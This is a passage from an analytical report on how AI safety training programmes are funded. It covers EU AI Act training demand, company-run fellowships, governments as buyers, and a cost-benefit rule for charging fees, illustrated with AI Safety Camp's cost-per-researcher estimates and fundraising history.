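The original duty seems to have brought in some customers. TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and training company, went from offering about 20 AI courses in 2024 to about 50 in 2025. Its *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025) names Article 4 as one reason for rising demand, and two of the three most-booked courses were about legal requirements.

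TÜV Rheinland has an interest in telling employers that others are signing up, but the enrolment it reports is modest. About 1,000 people took these courses between January and November 2025, an average of 20 per course. At an illustrative price of €1,000 per place, the courses would have brought in about €1 million, compared with total company revenue of more than €2.7 billion.

In *Jedes zweite Unternehmen ermöglicht KI-Fortbildungen* (2024), a survey that the German digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, published three months before the legal duty began, 48% of German companies offered no AI training. After a year of the duty, the figure had fallen only to 43% (Bitkom, 2026), though the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

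The TÜV Association, whose members also sell training, found faster growth. According to Kloepfel Consulting's *TÜV Study 2026* (2026), the association found that 27% of companies had trained staff to use AI by 2026, more than twice the share in 2024. Among companies with at least 250 employees, almost half had. The levels may differ so much between the surveys because Bitkom asked what training companies offer, while the TÜV Association asked what training they have done.

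Neither survey can show how much of the growth came from the law, because AI use rose over the same period. Interface cites Eurostat figures that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. Companies that have just bought an AI tool have good reason to train people whatever the law requires. A comparison with British companies, which have no legal duty to train staff in AI, would be more informative.

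By early October 2026, the weaker version had been in force for only about ten weeks, so it is too soon to measure its effect. It will probably reduce demand for paid courses somewhat, since companies no longer need to worry about whether their staff's knowledge is "sufficient".

#### What a compliant course would contain

Interface proposes three levels of training. Everyone in an organisation would learn what AI is and which risks it brings, such as invented facts and leaks of private data. People who use AI in their jobs would also learn to check its output. People who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would learn to recognise when a system is malfunctioning and when to override it.

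Training for overseers comes closest to AI safety, because it concerns human control over an AI system. It is also the level that the fewest employees need. A nonprofit could adapt what it knows about oversight for these employees, but a recruiter who must notice bias in a ranking of applicants needs different lessons from a researcher who studies deceptive models.

Interface also points out that employers' training tends to focus more on productivity than on the risks the law addresses, and that no published evidence shows any programme achieving what Article 4 requires. It advises against certificates in AI literacy for now, because they could become a formality and encourage untested courses.

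Training has no accepted measure of quality, so buyers are likely to choose by price or a familiar name, and a new AI safety course doesn't have a familiar name. But a small provider that tested participants before and after its course and published the results would have evidence of quality that its larger competitors seem to lack.

### Why AI companies pay for fellowships

AI companies, unlike other employers, expect to hire the graduates. But the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI teach general skills. A fellow who learns interpretability at Anthropic can use it at Google DeepMind, so Becker's theory predicts that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would pay for the training.

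Employers and AI companies that pay for training probably do so mainly to recruit. During a fellowship, a company can observe over several months how someone handles a failed experiment or responds to criticism, which it can't do in an interview of a few hours. Other employers see only the finished paper and a reference. The company running the fellowship can therefore make early offers to the people it most wants and avoid hiring some who interview well but work badly.

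Suppose a fellowship costs a company $60,000 per person in stipend, compute and mentors' time, and it hires three of every ten fellows. Each hire has then cost $200,000. That seems expensive, but the company has also received ten research projects on subjects it chose, and three new employees who already know their colleagues and tools. This knowledge of one workplace is specific training, and as Kessler and Lülfesmann would predict, it makes the general training more worthwhile to provide. (The figures are illustrative.)

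AI companies also benefit from general training that other people pay for. BlueDot names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers, and says its technical course prepares people for fellowships including Anthropic's. When a company hires one of these people, BlueDot has already paid for their introduction to the field.

BlueDot could in principle charge employers for introducing participants to them, as a recruitment agency does. A fee of 10% on a $150,000 salary would bring in $15,000, as much as 75 learners paying $200 each, and no applicant would have to pay. But BlueDot would earn most when people joined the richest companies, as it would with an income-share agreement. A flat fee, or a subscription that didn't depend on who was hired, would weaken the incentive to steer people towards those companies.

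#### The worry about independence

A sponsor influences its fellows most visibly by choosing their research questions, as both companies do to some extent. The hope of a job can also influence them, without any instruction. A fellow who finds that the sponsor's new safety method doesn't work has to tell the people who will decide whether to hire her. Even if they would welcome the news, she can't be sure of that beforehand, so she may choose a project less likely to disappoint them.

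Company fellowships can also affect where people later work. Someone who spends four months with a company's researchers and then gets a job offer there may never apply to a regulator or an independent testing organisation. A funder who wanted more people checking AI companies from outside would count that as a loss, even if the training was good.

Supporters of these fellowships can reply that the companies supply mentors, compute and jobs that the field would struggle to find elsewhere. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work at the companies that build them. Some of MATS's mentors also work at these companies, so grant funding doesn't remove the companies' influence.

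Compute is expensive too. At MATS's top rate of $16,000 a month per fellow, a charity with 100 fellows would need $4.8 million for three months of compute, before stipends. A large AI company already has the machines and the staff to run them.

The point about jobs matters because training is wasted if nobody hires the people who finish it. A company that expects to hire knows which skills it lacks and has reason to teach them well. But the reply is also weakest here, because the skills a company lacks may not be the ones the field lacks. The company might need people to make its models refuse dangerous requests, while the field is short of people who can audit those models.

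The problem is more serious for some research topics than others. A company has little reason to mind what a fellow discovers about the inner workings of a small model, but it has much more at stake in a study of whether its latest product is safe to release. The worry rests mostly on incentives. The terms of the fellowships would be better evidence, especially whether fellows can publish without the company's approval and whether they keep their stipend if they change to a project the company dislikes.

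A fellowship that a company runs itself brings no income to a training nonprofit. The company pays the fellows and its own mentors, and may compete with the nonprofit for both. It would become a customer only if it paid the nonprofit to select or teach people. Several companies could do this through a shared fund and let the nonprofit choose the fellows and projects, but each would have less influence than it has over its own programme.

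### Governments as customers

Governments spend heavily on AI training, but mostly for the public and for private-sector workers. In January 2026, the UK raised its target from 7.5 million to 10 million workers trained by 2030, according to Interface. Its partners include Google, Microsoft and IBM. People take free short courses developed by industry and earn a government-backed digital badge.

Germany also pays for free help, including what the Bundesnetzagentur describes as a network of about 100 AI instructors who run workshops for small and medium-sized companies. Finland's *Elements of AI*, a free online introduction launched in 2018, has had more than two million enrolments worldwide. An AI safety nonprofit that charged for a basic course would have to compete with all of these.

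Officials are a more promising audience, since a ministry that writes rules for AI companies needs people who understand what those companies tell it. Article 4 may also apply, because it covers organisations in every sector that use AI. Public bodies evidently buy professional training. IAPP charged public-sector and nonprofit staff €995 for its 2026 European conference, compared with €1,565 for other nonmembers, though a conference place is only a small part of a training budget.

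There is no known first-hand example from 2025 or 2026 of a government paying an AI safety nonprofit to train its officials. This may be partly because governments can get the training for free. BlueDot has alumni at the European Commission, NATO and the UK's AI Security Institute, though some may have joined after taking a course. A ministry that wants five officials to learn about AI control can tell them to apply to BlueDot.

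A nonprofit could still sell what the free course doesn't offer. A ministry might pay for a private class on its own timetable, with examples from a bill it is drafting, where officials can discuss confidential matters. The ministry would probably care more about AI risk than a typical company does, so the nonprofit could keep more of its usual syllabus.

Governments also face a serious risk that trained staff will leave. Public pay scales often give officials little extra for new technical skills. Compressed wages like these encourage an employer to train people only if other employers' offers are compressed as well. If a company would double the salary of an official who can evaluate AI models, the government may pay for the course and see little of the benefit. Requiring officials to stay for two years or repay the cost would reduce that risk, but it would put some of them off the training.

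### Does any AI safety nonprofit live on this money?

No AI safety nonprofit is known to earn a significant share of its income by selling training to employers, AI companies or governments.

CFAR once hoped to sell workshop places to companies, but the closest it had to a large sponsor was MIRI, itself a donor-funded charity. In 2019 MIRI owed CFAR $215,000, equal to about 14% of what CFAR received that year up to December.

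The lack of better examples is weak evidence, because few organisations publish a breakdown of who pays them. American charities' Form 990 returns are a good place to look, though a charity can report course fees without showing whether the student or her employer paid.

The Cloud Security Alliance comes closer to selling AI safety training to employers, but its main business is security standards, and its corporate members already pay for its services. It also asks for donations towards the certificate, and says in *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership* that they help to widen access and train staff at nonprofits. So even a well-known organisation with a $795 product uses donors' money for people who can't pay that price.

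An AI safety nonprofit with a budget of $1 million would have to sell 126 places a year at TAISE's price to bring in a tenth of its budget, before subtracting the cost of teaching. Twenty-six companies that each sent five people would be enough. It would be harder to persuade the same companies, or another 26, to send five more people each the next year.

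## When is fee income worth the applicants it loses?

If a grant could pay for a programme instead, charging participants makes sense only when the fees are worth more than the people they put off:

*charge if R > L × V*

*R* is fee revenue after the cost of collecting it, *L* is the number of future contributors the field loses because of the fee, and *V* is what a funder would pay to gain one contributor. The rule takes the funder's point of view. The funder can spend the fee revenue elsewhere, but it has to replace each lost contributor or do without them. *L* excludes applicants who refuse to pay but enter the field by another route.

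AI Safety Camp places newcomers in online research teams for three months. In January 2024, when it was close to shutting down, it told donors that it created one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding, a range that can stand in for *V*. Thirty participants paying $500 each would bring in $15,000. Losing 1.25 researchers would cancel that income if *V* is $12,000, and losing half a researcher (a 50% chance of losing one) would cancel it if *V* is $30,000.

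Most participants never become researchers, so an organiser also needs to know how many participants the camp can lose before the fee income is no longer worth it. The table assumes a camp with 100 participants a year.

| Yearly budget | Share who become researchers | Cost per researcher | Researchers lost that cancel $15,000 | Participants lost that cancel $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 | 2.5 | 25 |
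| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 | 1.25 | 25 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 | 0.25 | 5 |

The last column depends only on the cost of a place, which is $600 on the cheap camp and $3,000 on the expensive one. The share of participants who become researchers doesn't affect it, because halving that share doubles the cost of each researcher but also doubles the number of participants who have to leave before the field loses one. To end up with 30 paying participants, the cheap camp could lose 25 out of 55 before the fee did more harm than good, while the expensive one could lose only 5 out of 35. This assumes that the people who leave are as likely as the rest to become researchers.

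### How Arb Research reached the figure

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the estimate from Arb Research, a small research firm. Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online. Twenty-one of them had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one work afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

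The figure was higher in a survey of participants from all the camps, where four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. But only about a tenth of participants replied, and if the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the share falls to 1.6%. The assessment's final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

It then divided the organisers' proposed budgets, $60,000 to $300,000, by the number of researchers that 100 participants would produce. On these assumptions, a cheap camp would cost $6,000 to $12,000 per researcher and a full one $30,000 to $60,000. The published figures are the middle two, $12,000 and $30,000. The first combines the small budget with the low share and the second combines the large budget with the high share, so they don't describe the uncertainty about a single programme.

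The $58,000 version of AI Safety Camp described in its funding case might have produced fewer researchers than a more expensive camp, because it would have started the projects and then given the teams no continuous support.

The camp's later spending fits the published range fairly well. The tenth edition, in 2025, cost $189,000. If its 32 projects had five people each, as in the ninth edition, that is about $1,200 per person, or $12,000 to $24,000 per researcher at Arb's rates.

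The rates are uncertain. With eight people out of 101, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 15%. The assessment also had no comparison group, and participants were already interested in AI safety when they applied, so some of the eight might have published anyway. If the true share is 1.6%, each researcher cost about $37,000 on the small budget and $187,000 on the large one.

The estimate also credits the camp in full for people who needed other help. One alumnus attended the camp, then two rounds of MATS, and then lived on a research grant, but the $12,000 to $30,000 covers only the camp.

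The figure also doesn't measure how good the researchers are. A critic of the camp's appeal argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so a count of researchers leaves out what matters. If that is right, an organiser needs to know whether the fee would put off one of those few people, and can't learn that from an average.

Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the organisers paid $10,000 for the work and commented on a draft. Holton investigated independently and was surprised by how many researchers owed their positions to the camp. The assessment discloses all this and publishes its lower estimates, which makes it more trustworthy than a typical fundraising claim. An outside funder would still want to check the eight cases.

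### Estimates for other programmes

A search found no newer estimates of what other programmes spend per new researcher. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course had a similar conversion rate. It probably changed the careers of 20 people, just under 6% of its participants. ML4Good's bootcamps cost about €1,500 per place, so they would have to turn between 5% and 12.5% of participants into researchers for the cost per new researcher to be between €12,000 and €30,000.

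An older model, the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), tries to account for quality by counting "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year of full-time work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a subject as relevant to safety as making models resist deliberate attacks. The model gives more weight to work on more relevant subjects and less to work done later.

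In this model, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced 150 research years, at about $35 each. A $65,000 prize competition produced 26, at $2,500 each. Paying a scientist directly cost nearly $6,000 per research year. The social's 70-fold advantage over the competition is hard to believe, and the Center for AI Safety warns that most of the model's assumptions came from "a short moment of thought". The social's result depends on many people's research interests shifting very slightly.

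One of the Arb assessment's authors estimated AI Safety Camp's results in the same unit. The first estimate, based on $30,000 per researcher, was $3,000 per research year. A commenter pointed out that the model discounts later work by 20% a year and values an engineer at a tenth of a scientist, and the author revised the cost to about $13,000. If new researchers took three years to get started, the cost would double. Because the estimates change so much with the assumptions, none of these models could settle whether a particular course should charge $500.

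A commenter from MATS wrote that much of its value comes from helping people become competent researchers sooner, though they might have entered the field anyway. For such a programme, *L* should count lost years of work as well as lost people, because a fee that delays someone by a year does some harm even if it doesn't change their career.

### What would a funder pay?

The cost of producing a researcher is a fair value for *V* if the funder can use the fee money to produce another one at the same cost. It may not be able to. The MATS commenter thought training and mentorship limited the number of new researchers more than money did. If so, a replacement would cost more than the average, and the case for charging is weaker.

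Holton and Yagudin calculated that funding a safety researcher cost about $80,000 a year, using the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had previously supported the camp. If a funder would pay that much to gain a new researcher, losing about 0.19 of a researcher would cancel the $15,000.

But funders don't always want to pay these prices for researchers. AI Safety Camp struggled to find funding at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, said he was unexcited by almost all of its research directions and by the people leading them. He had considered funding only the few teams he liked. He also thought the quality had fallen since the earlier camps, including some of those Arb studied.

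So *V* depends on who is paying and which researchers they would get. A funder who shares Habryka's view would put a low value on the average participant and care about only a few of those the camp lost. The camp's organisers, who deliberately support ideas that others overlook, would put a higher value on the rest.

### How AI Safety Camp met its shortfall

AI Safety Camp had received grants from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The camp then froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money. By June 2023 this had cost three staff a year's salary. One left, and the other two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

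The ninth edition began with 130 participants and no money for a tenth. A private donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but Manifund would return the $7,000 unless pledges reached $28,000. A fee of about $215 per participant would have raised $28,000, and a fee of $450 would have covered the full budget for the cheap version of the tenth edition.

AI Safety Camp doesn't seem to have publicly considered charging participants. One reason may be that they spend three months helping with somebody else's project, which would be harder to charge for than a class.

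Some former participants donated to the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, gave the €5,000. He thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. His gift was worth more than ten $500 fees, and he made it after he knew what the camp had done for him. When a commenter asked whether alumni could fill the gap, an organiser replied that the camp had already asked them and received some donations.

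Donations to AI Safety Camp's appeal passed the minimum after Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks. According to the camp's next funding case, it raised $65,500 on Manifund for the tenth edition, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund who could make small grants themselves. The organisers also found money for back pay and the next edition's salaries.

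The camp saved money on its tenth edition by limiting stipends to research leads and team members from low-income countries. Cutting a $1,000 stipend helps a budget as much as charging a $1,000 fee, without the work of collecting it, but it can put people off in the same way. Applications still rose by 65% to 405. This is only weak evidence that the cut did little harm, because interest in AI safety was growing and applicants may not have known about the stipends when they applied.

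The eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp ran from January to April 2026. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, asked for up to $300,000 and raised $45,115, just over the $40,000 needed for a full programme. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records a 2025 grant of $90,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a promise to match up to $110,000 in donations.

That promise gave the camp a reason to ask for gifts instead of fees, because a $500 donation was worth $1,000 to it, while a $500 fee would presumably not have been matched. According to an appeal for the twelfth edition, $50,000 of the match was still unused, so donors had used about $60,000. The appeal put basic costs at $126,000. AI Safety Camp, which still depends on donations, wanted up to $54,000 more so that it could plan further ahead.

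Ellen, commenting on the previous appeal, wrote that the organisers got by on little in some years and suddenly received a large grant in others. Steadier income would let them plan later editions and organise them better.

### When no grant is available

Charging is easier to justify when a programme would otherwise close, because closing loses every future contributor. A fee that covers the costs then does some good as long as any of them still come. Suppose a free camp would produce eight researchers and a fee would cut that to four. If no other money is available, charging gains four researchers compared with closing.

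Organisers rarely know that they won't get a grant. In this example, if there is a 60% chance that a donor will rescue the programme, staying free produces 4.8 researchers on average, which is better than the four from charging. Below 50%, charging is better, even before counting the value of the fees. Donors did rescue AI Safety Camp, so a fee in early 2024 might have put off participants unnecessarily, though the organisers couldn't have known that at the time.

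The fee also has to be high enough to keep the programme open. If half of the 130 participants refused to pay, the other 65 would have to pay about $890 each for the $58,000 version, and that price would put off more of them. Closing would free the organisers for other work, which might be more useful than a much smaller camp. But AI Safety Camp argues that restarting a programme after its organisers have left costs more than keeping it going. That makes a temporary fee more attractive if grants are likely to return.

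### When good applicants outnumber places

A programme with many good applicants can replace the people who refuse to pay, so it loses only the difference in quality between them and their replacements. Suppose a course has 30 places, and a $500 fee puts off half of the people the course would have chosen, each of whom had a 10% chance of becoming a researcher. If nobody replaces them, the course earns $7,500 and loses 1.5 researchers, worth $18,000 to $45,000 on the camp's figures. If it fills the 15 places with people who have an 8% chance, it earns $15,000 and loses 0.3 researchers, worth $3,600 to $9,000.

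Fee income is worth the lost applicants only in the second case. Even there, the argument for charging is less convincing if a few people matter far more than the rest, because the thirty-first-best applicant may be a poor substitute for the best. A programme this popular is also more likely to get a grant, so it may need fees least.

### When the people paying are professionals

Charging is easiest to justify for people who would come even if they had to pay. If ten of the 30 participants are well-paid professionals who won't mind a $500 fee, the course can raise $5,000 from them, admit the other 20 for free, and lose almost nobody. Charging employers would also bring in money without putting many applicants off.

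Some AI Safety Camp participants are working professionals, because they can take part alongside a job. One donor to the camp, Erik Leklem, was leaving a US government career in national security to work on AI safety, and gave partly to show his appreciation. But professionals don't always have money to spare, especially if they are about to give up a salary.

A course that charges only professionals also has to keep its free places. If it chooses a banker over a promising student because the banker pays, the student counts towards *L*, even though the course would not have charged the student.

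### When collecting fees takes staff time

The cost of collecting fees always reduces the gain from charging. AI Safety Camp budgets $7,000 a month for each organiser. If one organiser spent two weeks setting prices, chasing payments and considering requests for aid, the $15,000 in fee income would shrink to $11,500, and losing between 0.4 and 1 researcher would cancel that out. If the work took a month, $8,000 would be left, and losing between 0.3 and 0.7 of a researcher would cancel that out.
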